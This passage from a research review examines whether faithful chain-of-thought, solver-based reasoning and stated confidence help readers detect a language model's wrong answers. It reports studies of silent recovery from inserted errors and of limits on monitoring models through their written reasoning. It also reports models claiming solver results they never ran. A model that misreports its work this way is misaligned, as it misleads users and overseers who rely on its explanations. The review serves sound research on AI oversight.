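Ye and colleagues tested this with code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, on school word problems, harder word problems that need several equations, and questions about family relationships.

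| Outcome (share of questions) | Word problems | Word problems with several equations | Family relationships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 71.8% | 69.4% | 68.3% |
| Wrong answer with no warning | 21.2% | 20.6% | 7.7% |
| No answer: contradictory formulas | 1.5% | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| No answer: several solutions | 3.4% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| No answer: error or time-out | 2.1% | 2.6% | 3.5% |
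| Accuracy when the system answered | 77.2% | 77.1% | 89.9% |

Abstaining helped most with family relationships, where accuracy rose from 68.3% on all questions to 89.9% on the answered ones. The system withheld an answer on 76% of the questions it failed there, but on only 25% of the ordinary word problems it failed. It answered the other three quarters incorrectly, with no sign of error. Formulas can contradict each other only if they overlap, and a word problem usually gives just enough numbers to determine the answer, so a wrong formula often causes no contradiction.

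Ye and colleagues compared this with having the model write an ordinary program, which gives a warning only if it crashes or times out. On the problems with several equations, the programs gave wrong answers without warning 52.5% of the time, compared with 20.6% for SatLM. SatLM left only 10% of the questions unanswered, so much of the difference came from solving more problems correctly.

### Solver-based systems since 2023

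Researchers still build systems of this kind, and the same errors persist. According to *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), these systems now cover planning and optimisation as well as logic. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) still reports separately how often programs run and how often the ones that run are right, because a program can fail to run, or run and give a wrong answer.

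*Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) describes a five-stage system whose errors occurred mainly in the four stages that a language model handles. For open models, including DeepSeek-V3, the most common problem was formal code that the solver couldn't run. Other errors came without that warning. Sometimes the code ran but misrepresented the problem, and sometimes the model misread the solver's output and chose the wrong label. When the model misread the output, the formal steps could be perfect and the answer still wrong, though a reader could notice that the steps support a different answer.

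Translations can be too strong or too weak. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) discusses mistakes in translating words like "all" and "some". If a model translates "some birds can fly" as "all birds can fly", a solver can prove that penguins fly, and every step of the proof will be valid. The paper also tests for contradictions by checking whether the solver can prove "False" in place of the conclusion. That test would not catch the penguin case, because nothing in the formulas contradicts the claim that all birds can fly.

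The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives an example of a translation that is too weak. The correct conclusion is that Harry gains knowledge, but the solver returned "uncertain" because the translation omitted that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. This result would be a useful warning if the system treated it as a reason to abstain. But in some question sets, including FOLIO, "uncertain" is a possible answer, so the system gives a wrong answer.

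*Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models made translation errors in legal reasoning, adding assumptions that weren't in the source text, such as an obligation that survives the end of a contract. A more basic problem was that models reported results as if a solver had produced them when they hadn't run the code. A model that does this has gone back to informal reasoning, so its formal steps are no longer a faithful explanation. Users of these systems should therefore check that the solver ran.

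The evidence so far suggests that models are poor at finding their own translation mistakes. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* cites studies in which models were bad at locating errors but good at repairing them once someone had pointed them out.

### When a model states its confidence

A statement like "I'm 90% sure" is a very simple explanation. It describes one feature of how the model reached its answer, namely how strongly it favoured that answer over the alternatives. The statement is faithful if it matches the model's internal certainty, and calibrated if it matches how often the model is right.

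Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured the first property. They gave five models from Google and OpenAI factual questions from two collections and compared two numbers for each answer A:

conf(A) = 1 − (share of 20 further answers to the same question that contradict A)

faithfulness = 1 − |dec(A) − conf(A)|

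The decisiveness dec(A) is the probability that a reader would assign to A being true, judging only from the wording. Another model, Gemini Ultra, estimated it. Suppose a model answers that Barack Obama was born in 1961, and 18 of 20 further answers agree, so its confidence is 0.9. If the model stated the year without hedging, the answer's decisiveness would be 1 and its faithfulness 0.9. If the model wrote that it had no idea but would guess 1961, the answer's decisiveness might be 0.2 and its faithfulness 0.3.

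To compare models fairly, Yona and colleagues averaged these scores with equal weight on every level of confidence. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, because its faithfulness at each level equals the confidence, and the levels average 0.5. Without special instructions, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because they never hedged. Asking them to express uncertainty helped a little. Gemini Ultra had the best result, 0.70 on one of the collections, and GPT-4 reached 0.63. Even then, the models often hedged when they were internally confident and sounded certain when they weren't.

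Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, repeated the experiment with 16 models and ten sets of questions. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple instruction for each set. Instructions that encouraged the models to reflect on their own certainty worked better, raising GPT-4o-mini from 0.57 to 0.75 on one set. The models expressed their certainty more faithfully, but their accuracy stayed about the same, so whether this helps a reader find errors depends on how well that certainty predicts whether an answer is correct.

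Yes, a faithful explanation can fail to show that an answer is wrong. Yona and colleagues describe a case in which a model has learned from conspiracy channels and is very sure of something false. Writing "I'm sure" would be faithful to its confidence but would mislead anyone who took its word for it, while hedging to match its accuracy would misrepresent that confidence.

### A truthful "90% sure"

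Suppose a model answers 100 questions and says "I'm 90% sure" each time. Its internal confidence is 0.9 for every answer, so the statements are faithful, but only 60 of the answers are right. A reader who believes the statements expects 10 errors, but there are 40.

Underestimating the risk of error can be costly. Suppose a wrong answer costs the reader £10 and checking an answer costs £2. If the reader thinks the risk of error is 10%, the expected loss is £1 per answer, so checking doesn't seem worthwhile. But if the true risk is 40%, the expected loss is £4. Over 100 answers, a reader who skips the checks can expect to lose £400, when checking them all would have cost £200.

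Now suppose the model answers another 100 questions with "I'm 50% sure", which is also faithful, and gets 30 of them right. The stated confidence is too high in both groups, but it distinguishes the more accurate group from the less accurate one. The table shows the average penalty for three readers who estimate the probability that each answer is right. As in the formula for usable information, the penalty is −log₂ of the probability the reader gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

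| Reader | Average penalty (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| Knows only that 45% of the answers are right | 0.99 |
| Knows how often each statement has been right in the past | 0.93 |
| Takes each statement at face value | 1.21 |

The same faithful statements help a reader who knows the model's record and harm one who doesn't. Adjusting the statements to "60%" and "30%" removes the harm, but then they no longer describe the model's internal certainty. The adjustment also can't separate right from wrong answers within a group. Yona and colleagues note that if a model couldn't distinguish its true statements from its false ones at all, calibration would require it to hedge everything equally, which would make the hedges useless.

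Liu and colleagues found that methods designed to make a model's confidence match its accuracy can reduce faithfulness. They tested three such methods on four models and four sets of questions. The simplest, which rescales all of a model's probabilities by one number, had little effect on faithfulness or improved it in most cases. The other two lowered faithfulness from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29.

They also checked whether faithful wording tended to go with well-calibrated internal confidence. They describe the link as weak in most settings, with correlations below 0.25 in size, but only 16 of their 32 correlations are that small. For the four models from the open Tulu3 family, the correlations between faithfulness and calibration error ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, meaning that their words tended to be more faithful on question sets where their internal confidence was a worse guide to the truth.

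### Are these explanations only partly faithful?

Critics could reply that none of this counts against full faithfulness. A Datalog program doesn't describe how the model translated the question, and "I'm 90% sure" doesn't describe where the belief came from. If the explanations included these things, the errors might be visible.

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this gap by claiming faithfulness only for the step from the program to the answer. Pan and colleagues go further, writing that the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". But the solver computes the answer from the formulas whether or not they are correct. Requiring correct formulas would tie faithfulness to right answers by definition, as Barez and colleagues do by requiring a correct procedure.

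Including the missing parts would sometimes help. If an explanation showed that the model took a statistic from a satirical website, most readers would reject the answer. But often the fuller explanation would be much the same for true and false beliefs. A model might have learned both Napoleon's birthplace and the mistake about his height from thousands of ordinary web pages, so it could explain either belief by saying that many pages agree on it. When a model mistranslates a question into formulas, a reader who has the question can already compare the two, and a description of how the model confused "below" with "above" would mainly save time.

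The reply also doesn't affect the verb program or the journey planner, because their explanations, like the lender's rule, leave nothing out. A fuller account could be even harder to evaluate for readers who already struggle with explanations. A complete record of the translation step would contain billions of numbers, and someone who can't follow ten lines of Datalog couldn't find the mistake in it.

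## When does faithfulness make errors easier to spot?

Faithfulness makes errors easier to spot when the answer depends on the written steps and the reader can check them. A mistake in a step then tends to reach the answer, so finding one is a good reason to reject the answer. If the answer comes from some other computation, a mistake in the written steps need not affect it.

### The same slip in two models

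Suppose a café buys 12 boxes of 8 cups and breaks 15 cups, leaving 96 − 15 = 81. Two models asked how many cups are left both write "12 × 8 = 98" in their explanations. The first model subtracts 15 from 98 and answers 83. The second doesn't use its written steps to reach its answer, and answers 81. A reader who checks the multiplication with a calculator finds the same error in both explanations and rejects both answers, so the reader catches the wrong answer but also raises a false alarm about the correct one.

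Suppose each model answers 1,000 questions, makes a slip in 200 explanations, and gets 180 answers wrong. In the second model, the slips are unrelated to which answers are wrong.

| | Answer computed from the steps | Steps are decoration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slip, wrong answer | 180 | 36 |
| Slip, right answer (false alarm) | 20 | 164 |
| No slip, wrong answer (missed error) | 0 | 144 |
| No slip, right answer | 800 | 656 |
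| Chance that an answer with a slip is wrong | 90% | 18% |
| Error-predictive value for a reader who finds every slip | 0.59 bits | 0 bits |

The second column is an extreme case. A model that confuses 96 with 98 may make that mistake both in its text and in the computation behind its answer. By the false-premise argument, reasons made up to support a wrong answer also tend to include false ones.

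The answer's dependence on the steps is also only one part of faithfulness, since a chain of thought can determine the answer and still omit a hint that influenced it.

### Inserted mistakes and silent recovery

Researchers can measure how often a mistake in the reasoning reaches the answer by inserting one. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*. For each model, they took word problems it had solved correctly with valid reasoning, changed one number in the reasoning, deleted everything after that number, and had the model continue. They checked by hand that the changed number mattered, so a right answer meant that the model had recovered from the mistake.

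They also sorted the recoveries by hand. In the main text, they call a recovery faithful if the model identifies the mistake and then corrects it, and unfaithful if nothing in the model's output identifies the mistake. Under their detailed rules, which were looser, they also counted a recovery as faithful if the model redid the calculation or gave the correct number straight after the wrong one, without comment. The "visible" column below therefore includes some recoveries where the model never explicitly identified the mistake. The figures are for GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

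| Model | Change to the number | Visible recovery | Silent recovery | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | +1 | 50.7% | 28.4% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 81.1% | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 2.7% | 65.0% | 32.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 1.8% | 87.9% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 2.6% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 7.0% | 72.3% | 20.7% |

A visible recovery does little harm to a reader because the correction is in the text, so the false alarms come from silent recoveries. If we set visible recoveries aside and assume that none of the wrong answers came with a correction, an uncorrected slip of 1 meant a wrong answer 42% of the time for GPT-4, 33% for Claude 3 Opus and 70% for Llama 3. For a slip of 101, the figures were 12%, 10% and 22%. The larger slips, which a reader would notice more easily, were therefore a worse guide to whether the answer was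 wrong.

A mistake was much more likely to reach the answer when it was repeated. GPT-4 recovered 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the set of problems, when it could copy the correct number from earlier in the text. When the changed number was the result of a new calculation, it recovered 74% to 79% of the time. When the researchers planted the wrong result in two places, it recovered only 26% to 54% of the time.

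One of these cases shows that a recovery can be partial. Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha, so the three have $400 together. The researchers changed Samantha's $125 to $123 in both places where it appeared. The model used the wrong figure to calculate that Daisy had $173. In the final sum, it went back to the correct $125 for Samantha without mentioning the correction, but it kept Daisy's $173 and answered $398.

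Yee and colleagues found that larger mistakes led GPT-4 to recover visibly more often and silently less often, while Claude 3 Opus, for the most part, recovered silently more often. They interpret this as evidence that visible and silent recovery have distinct mechanisms, which is plausible but hard to establish from the models' text alone.

### Mistakes that models make themselves

Mistakes inserted into a model's reasoning may not be representative of the mistakes it makes on its own. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the two kinds in three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and the smaller Qwen3-4B. These models write long reasoning and then a separate final answer. The researchers inserted errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" into the reasoning. In one example, the error led the reasoning to conclude $20, but the model's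 final answer was the correct $18.

The R1 models recovered from the error without correcting it in their reasoning on 55% to 78% of GSM8K questions, and corrected it openly on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly on 43% and recovered silently on 20%. The silent recoveries persisted when Phan and colleagues hid the question, so the models weren't simply solving the problem again.

When no mistakes were inserted into the reasoning, it reached a wrong conclusion but was followed by a right answer on at most 1.9% of questions. Based on the published shares, when the reasoning on GSM8K reached a wrong conclusion without an inserted mistake, the final answer was also wrong about 89% to 95% of the time.

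A likely reason is that an inserted mistake conflicts with what the model can work out, while the model's own mistake usually doesn't. A model that calculates 12 × 8 as 98 in its reasoning will probably use 98 in its answer too. Experiments with inserted mistakes may therefore overstate how often readers meet false alarms in ordinary use. They are more relevant when the mistake comes from outside the model, such as from a faulty search result or a tampered document.

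Phan and colleagues' comparison looks only at the conclusion of the reasoning, so it misses slips along the way that never affected that conclusion. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines these. Of 237 reasoning traces, 24 reached the right answer despite an error:

- Eight errors were in a line of thought that the model abandoned, or the model repaired them before it concluded.
- Seven were in side remarks.
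- Seven were numerical or algebraic errors that didn't change the conclusion.
- Two were real failures in the argument for the answer.

A reader who rejected every answer with an error in its trace would have wrongly rejected all 24. Checking whether the conclusion depended on the faulty step would have avoided most of these false alarms, but that takes more work than spotting the error.

### Harder questions

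How much a model relies on its reasoning steps varies with how hard it finds the question. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this mainly on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model. They took 7,691 questions that the model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the reasoning, removed the steps after it, and had the model continue. They sorted the 21,238 resulting continuations by whether the model ignored the altered step, corrected it openly, or followed it to a wrong answer.

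They repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how often the altered step led to a wrong answer, with each model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

| Questions | Gemma | Llama | DeepSeek distilled model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
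| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

All three models followed the altered step more often on sets of questions where they were less accurate. But the DeepSeek model followed it much less often than the other two on the knowledge and hard reasoning questions. Jia and Mu suggest that its reasoning training made it check its work more, and they add that their filter for long answers may have distorted its mix of questions.

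The school problems were also the only set in which the researchers had altered numbers instead of statements, so they tested the missing combinations. False statements about the school problems led Gemma to a wrong answer 6.5% of the time, close to the 3.9% for altered numbers. On hard multi-step arithmetic, altered numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, 16 times as often as on the school problems. Difficulty explained nearly all of the variation that the researchers' statistical model could account for, and the type of alteration explained less than 1%.

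The labels are less reliable than these figures suggest. Another language model, Claude Haiku, assigned many of them, and the share of non-wrong outcomes it labelled "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how the researchers worded its instructions. The wording didn't affect the share of wrong answers. But when two people checked a random sample, they attributed wrong answers to the altered step in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% under the paper's labels. The three sets stayed in the same order, with 15% for knowledge questions and 0% for school problems.

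Jia and Mu are pessimistic about monitoring a model by reading its reasoning. They conclude that on easy questions the reasoning carries no signal, and on hard ones the model follows a wrong step before a monitor can intervene. The first problem applies to inserted mistakes, but Phan and colleagues' results suggest that a model's own mistakes do carry a signal on easy questions. The second problem matters for a system that acts as it reasons, such as one that sends payments. It matters much less for someone who reads the explanation before deciding whether to accept the answer, because they can still find the wrong step.

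Models can do some tasks only by writing out the steps, and on these tasks they depend almost entirely on what they wrote. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, gave 25 open models a puzzle with four letters in four boxes and a list of swaps. The models wrote down the arrangement after each swap. Suppose a model correctly writes B, A, C, D, and Xin changes this line to B, A, D, C. If the next instruction is to swap boxes 1 and 3, a model that follows the altered line writes D, A, B, C, and a model that recovers writes C, A, B, D.

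Without written steps, even the best models did no better than chance (1 in 24) once there were four or more swaps. With written steps, the two 14B versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 gave the answer implied by the altered line 97% and nearly 100% of the time. No model returned to the correct arrangement more than 6% of the time, so an altered line almost always came with a wrong answer.

A faulty line is more informative for some models than for others. The smallest Qwen3 models followed the altered line only 16% to 18% of the time because they were bad at tracking the boxes. Most of their answers to long problems were wrong with or without the alteration, so a reader would have learned little from finding the altered line. Among the capable models, larger ones depended more on the written steps. Lanham and colleagues had found the opposite, probably because larger models could answer more of the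 questions in that study without written steps.

### Languages a model knows less well

If models lean on their reasoning when they can't recall the answer, they should do so more in languages for which they had less training text. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, tested this with four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and the same 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages. In one of their tests, a larger model replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite, such as "from" with "to". They then measured the drop in the answer's log-probability:

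Δ log p = log P(answer | question, reasoning) − log P(answer | question, altered reasoning)

On knowledge questions, such as those about medicine and world religions, the altered word lowered the answer's probability in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. The threshold for a drop was 0.01, so a fall from 90% to 89% would count.

Far fewer answers actually changed, but the pattern was similar. On knowledge questions that a model had answered in a valid form in both languages, the altered word changed the Yoruba answer alone 80 times and the English answer alone 9 times. On mathematics and logic questions, where the model has to work out the answer in any language, the counts were 73 and 40.

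Someone looking for errors needs to know whether a mistake in the reasoning turns right answers into wrong ones. Models answer fewer questions correctly in Yoruba, and a mistake can't spoil an answer that was already wrong, so Resck and colleagues repeated the analysis on correct answers only. In the full data, each tenfold drop in the amount of text available in a language increased the average Δ log p by 0.16 on knowledge questions. With correct answers only, the increase was 0.08 and no longer statistically significant. The difference between knowledge and reasoning questions fell from 0.17 to 0.10 but remained significant.

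The Yoruba results also rest on a selected group of answers, since the models produced valid reasoning and a valid answer for only 35% of the Yoruba questions, compared with 97% of the English ones. Resck and colleagues suggest that reading a model's reasoning may be most informative in languages with little training text. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but they measured how altering the reasoning affects the answers, not how well anyone can pick out the wrong answers.

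Readers also can't easily tell which answers depend on the reasoning. Answers depended on it much more in languages where the models were less confident (across languages, average confidence and average dependence had a correlation of −0.97). Within a single language, though, less confident answers depended on the reasoning no more than confident ones did.

### Reading errors from inside the model

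The written steps are only an indirect view of the computation Z. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to predict whether a step was wrong from a map of the computation that produced it. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and three kinds of problem: true-or-false logic expressions, arithmetic expressions, and GSM8K word problems. The method has four stages:

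1. They replace certain blocks in each layer of the model with transcoders. A transcoder is a network trained to give nearly the same output as the block it replaces, but through a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as multiplication.
2. For each written step, they start from the model's output and trace backwards to find which features and input words contributed most to it. The result is an attribution graph, in which the points are words, features and possible outputs, and the weighted lines show how strongly one influenced another.
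3. They prune the graph to the parts that account for most of the influence (80%, for example) and summarise it in numbers. These include how many features were active, how strongly, how densely they were connected, and how certain the output was.
4. They train a classifier, built from many small decision trees, to predict from these numbers whether the step is right or wrong. A larger Llama model supplied the labels, and for the logic and arithmetic problems a program had to agree with it.

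The table shows the AUROC for telling wrong steps from right ones, depending on the problems used to train the classifier.

| Trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same kind of problem | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Logic | – | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | – | 0.57 |
| Word problems | 0.46 | 0.55 | – |
| All three kinds | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
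| Best rival method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The graphs therefore contain information about errors, but what an error looks like depends on the task. A classifier trained on one kind of problem often did little better than guessing on another, and in two cases it did worse. Training on all three kinds helped, but that requires labelled mistakes from every kind of problem the reader cares about.

A method with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. When set to catch 95% of the wrong steps, the method also flagged 37% of the right steps in arithmetic and about 80% in the other two sets. Only 0.2% of the logic steps were wrong, so in 10,000 logic steps the method would catch 19 of the 20 wrong ones while flagging about 7,900 right ones.

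The ten rival methods used the model's output probabilities or its internal activity, and none used the text of the step itself, so the comparison doesn't show how much the graphs would add for someone who can check the text. In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It worked out 5 + 9 = 14, then multiplied 14 by 7 too early and ended with 105. The classifier flagged the premature multiplication, but a reader who knows the order of operations would also spot it.

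Zhao and colleagues used the graph to find a cause of the error, an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When they switched it off and reran the step, the model added first and reached the correct answer, 147. A mistake in the text can't establish a cause by itself, because the text might not have influenced the answer. They present the method as a scientific instrument and say that it needs too much computing to be a practical checker. The graph also describes a modified copy of the model, because the transcoders only approximate the parts they replace.

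Simpler probes of internal activity can also pick up the wrong signal. Jia and Mu's probes seemed to predict with 99.9% accuracy whether Gemma would ignore, correct or follow an altered step. When Jia and Mu replaced their keyword-based labels with Claude Haiku's, accuracy on the same internal data fell to 75.0%. The probes had partly learned to recognise which kind of alteration the researchers had used.

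### Training models to be more faithful

If a mistake in the reasoning steps is a stronger sign of a wrong answer when the model depends on those steps, then training a model to depend on them might make its errors easier to find. A brief search found no experiment that tested this directly by making a model more faithful and then measuring whether readers or automated checkers got better at telling its wrong answers from its right ones.

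Some work trains models to reason more faithfully. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, train models to write an executable graph of calculations, which a program then runs to get the answer. The training rewards valid graphs, correct answers and overlap with a reference graph. They report higher accuracy than other training on graphs, outputs up to five or six times shorter than with standard methods, and answers that tend to come from the graph. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) proposes another training method. Young suggests future research on training that improves faithfulness without reducing performance.

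Making the answer depend on the written steps could make errors in those steps a better warning of a wrong answer, but by making the model less accurate. In the café example, a model trained this way would answer 83 where it used to answer 81, so a reader who rejects the answer because of "12 × 8 = 98" would now be right. Silent recovery is useful, and removing it turns false alarms into real errors unless training also makes the steps more accurate.

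A better target may be to have the model report its recoveries. Yee and colleagues tried a simple version of this by adding "being careful to notice and fix any mistakes" to the instructions. On GSM8K, Claude 3 Opus's visible recoveries rose from 3% to 16% and its silent ones fell from 66% to 61%, so most were still silent. Its total recovery rate also rose, from 70% to 77%, so the model became more open without losing accuracy.

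Training for other purposes can also change how much a model depends on its steps, though the evidence is mixed. In Xin's box puzzle, Qwen3 models with at least 4B parameters followed an altered line about as often with post-training as without it, with rates differing by at most 0.03. The DeepSeek model that Jia and Mu tested, which had learned from a reasoning model, followed altered steps much less often than Gemma or Llama on two of the three question sets.

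A direct test would compare the same model before and after faithfulness training on the same questions, showing readers each answer's confidence score both with and without the explanation. It would also have to account for any change in accuracy. If training cut the model's error rate from 20% to 10%, readers would accept fewer wrong answers even if the explanations had become no better at exposing them.

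## Do measured faithfulness and correct answers go together?

Whether measured faithfulness goes with correct answers depends on what the measure counts as unfaithful. Under one definition, unfaithful reasoning occurs mostly with wrong answers. Under another, it occurs almost entirely with right answers, and under a third, it has no consistent link with either.

### Comparing whole models

The same-answer test counts a chain of thought as unfaithful if the model gives the same answer without it. In 2024, Bentham and colleagues applied this test to Llama 2, Pythia, and FLAN (FLAN-T5 and the larger FLAN-UL2), three families of open models that are now several generations old. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each model and question set, the researchers compared the unfaithfulness score with the model's accuracy.

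The raw faithfulness score had almost no relationship with accuracy (R², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, was 0.025). After the correction for models that favour one letter, R² rose to 0.74, and the more accurate models looked less faithful. This pattern didn't show in the raw score because weak and strong models both scored high.

A small calculation shows why the corrected score follows accuracy. Suppose a model gets a share a of four-option questions right, with or without written reasoning. Suppose also that its two attempts are independent and that its wrong picks are spread evenly over the three wrong options. The chance that both attempts give the same answer is:

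P(same) = a² + (1 − a)²/3

This comes to 25% for a model that is right 30% of the time, 41% for one that is right 60% of the time, and 81% for one that is right 90% of the time. A model that ignores the letters will pick the same letter about a quarter of the time after a shuffle, so dividing by that rate gives corrected scores of about 1.0, 1.7 and 3.3. The corrected score more than triples, although the calculation doesn't depend on whether the written steps describe how the model reasons.

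The calculation also suggests that, for the model that is right 60% of the time, 87% of the answers that stayed the same would be right, compared with 41% of those that changed. The answers that the test classifies as unfaithful would therefore be safer to accept. The gap would probably be narrower in practice, because real models tend to repeat their own mistakes.

Bentham and colleagues don't accept that a more accurate model must have less faithful reasoning. Highly capable models such as GPT-4 often write reasoning that looks sensible to people. If the score measured faithfulness correctly, these models would have to reason differently from people on the tasks they do well. Bentham and colleagues suggest that capable models may already hold the information in the written steps and can use it without writing it down. In that case, the test shows only that the model didn't need the text,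 which could still be true. They advise against using the score to measure faithfulness.

### Labelling single answers by hand

Using faithfulness to identify which of a model's answers are wrong requires a label for each answer, not just a comparison between models. Shen and colleagues collected such labels for FaithCoT-Bench. They took 100 questions each from a logic exam (LogiQA), a test of common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and algebra problems (AQuA), plus 78 hard biomedical questions (HLE-Bio). Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them with a chain of thought.

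Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled the chains in three rounds:

1. Each expert worked alone, deciding whether the chain was faithful, how confident they were, and which steps were to blame if it wasn't.
2. They discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure.
3. They checked each other's labels and discarded any case they couldn't settle.

Their agreement after discussion was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the subject. But this doesn't measure how often two people would agree if they worked separately.

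The experts couldn't observe the model's computation, so they looked for signs in the text. They marked a chain as unfaithful if it seemed to rationalise an answer the model had already chosen (42% of the unfaithful cases) or if the reasoning had gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps (58%). The most common single sign was a skipped step. According to their instructions, the task was "not about whether the final answer is correct", and a chain with factual or logical errors could still be faithful.

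Some of the published examples show how much judgement the labelling took. In one, a model traced the word "coma" to a Greek word for deep sleep and correctly concluded that it had never been an abbreviation. The label is unfaithful because the model supposedly overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation, but it is hard to see which earlier conclusion it overturned. In another, the model chose the wrong answer to a question about which ethnic group loves dancing, and the only comment in the note is that it "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning".

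A third example has a bad explanation and a right answer. The question describes a New Yorker who became notorious in the 1980s and asks, "His name is 'Bernie' what?" The model gave a garbled account of an incident on the subway and decided that the answer had to start with "Bernie", but then chose the correct option, "Goetz", which doesn't.

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, so the labels may be better evidence of whether the reasoning looks sound and complete than of whether it matches the model's computation.

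### What the labels say about wrong answers

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, counted 1,303 answers with a usable label in the version of FaithCoT-Bench that was public in May 2026.

| | Faithful reasoning | Unfaithful reasoning | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 682 | 107 | 789 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 | 514 |
| Total | 963 | 340 | 1,303 |
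| Share of answers that were wrong | 29% | 69% | 39% |

Answers with unfaithful reasoning were more than twice as likely to be wrong as answers with faithful reasoning. But 281 of the 514 wrong answers (55%) still came with faithful reasoning, because faithful reasoning was much more common.

Using these labels to reject every answer with unfaithful reasoning would raise accuracy among the remaining answers from 61% to 71%. It would catch 233 wrong answers, miss 281, and discard 107 right ones. Learning the label reduces the uncertainty about whether an answer is wrong from 0.97 bits to 0.88, so the label's error-predictive value is 0.09 bits. Checking whether InstructGPT's explanations were true removed 0.52 bits on Ye and Durrett's artificial puzzles, although the models and questions were very different.

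Each answer in the release has a code from 1 to 4 that combines correctness with faithfulness, but the documentation originally swapped right and wrong. Someone who relied on it would have reached the opposite conclusion, that 71% of the answers with faithful reasoning were wrong, compared with 31% of those with unfaithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues found the mistake by comparing the codes with the models' stored answers and the answer key. For example, 679 of the 682 stored answers coded as faithful and right matched the key. The maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026.

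The counts in the release also differ from those in the published paper. The paper reports 189 faithful and wrong, 204 unfaithful and wrong, 605 faithful and right, and 185 unfaithful and right, a total of 1,183. Angdembay and colleagues link the gap to revisions of the release and report that nobody can recover the older labels from public files. The extra cases can't fully explain the gap, because the number of right answers with unfaithful reasoning fell from 185 in the paper to 107 in the release, so someone must have relabelled or removed some of them.

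The release allows two more checks on the figures. Its separate yes-or-no faithfulness label differs from the four-way code in 56 cases. Another 106 cases have no readable stored answer, and 80 of these are coded as faithful and wrong. This table gives the same three percentages for each way of counting.

| Source of the counts | Wrong, if unfaithful | Wrong, if faithful | Share of wrong answers with faithful reasoning |
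| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release, four-way code | 69% | 29% | 55% |
| Release, separate yes-or-no label | 68% | 27% | 49% |
| Release, only cases with a readable answer | 66% | 23% | 49% |
| Published paper | 52% | 24% | 48% |

In every row, a wrong answer is at least twice as likely when the reasoning is unfaithful, but about half of the wrong answers have faithful reasoning. The 69% figure is less certain because it falls to 52% with the paper's counts. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the release.

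Shen and colleagues describe the association as weak. They measure it with φ, a correlation between two yes-or-no properties that is 0 when there is no link and 1 when the link is perfect. φ is 0.286 for their printed counts and about 0.35 for the release.

Part of the association may come from difficulty. On the logic questions, Shen and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning in 18% of the easy cases and 38% of the hard ones. Hard questions also lead to more wrong answers, so unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers could rise together even if neither caused the other. The association can also disappear when we compare models. On the algebra problems, Qwen was more accurate than Llama (88.6% against 75.3%) but had more unfaithful chains (26% against 22%).

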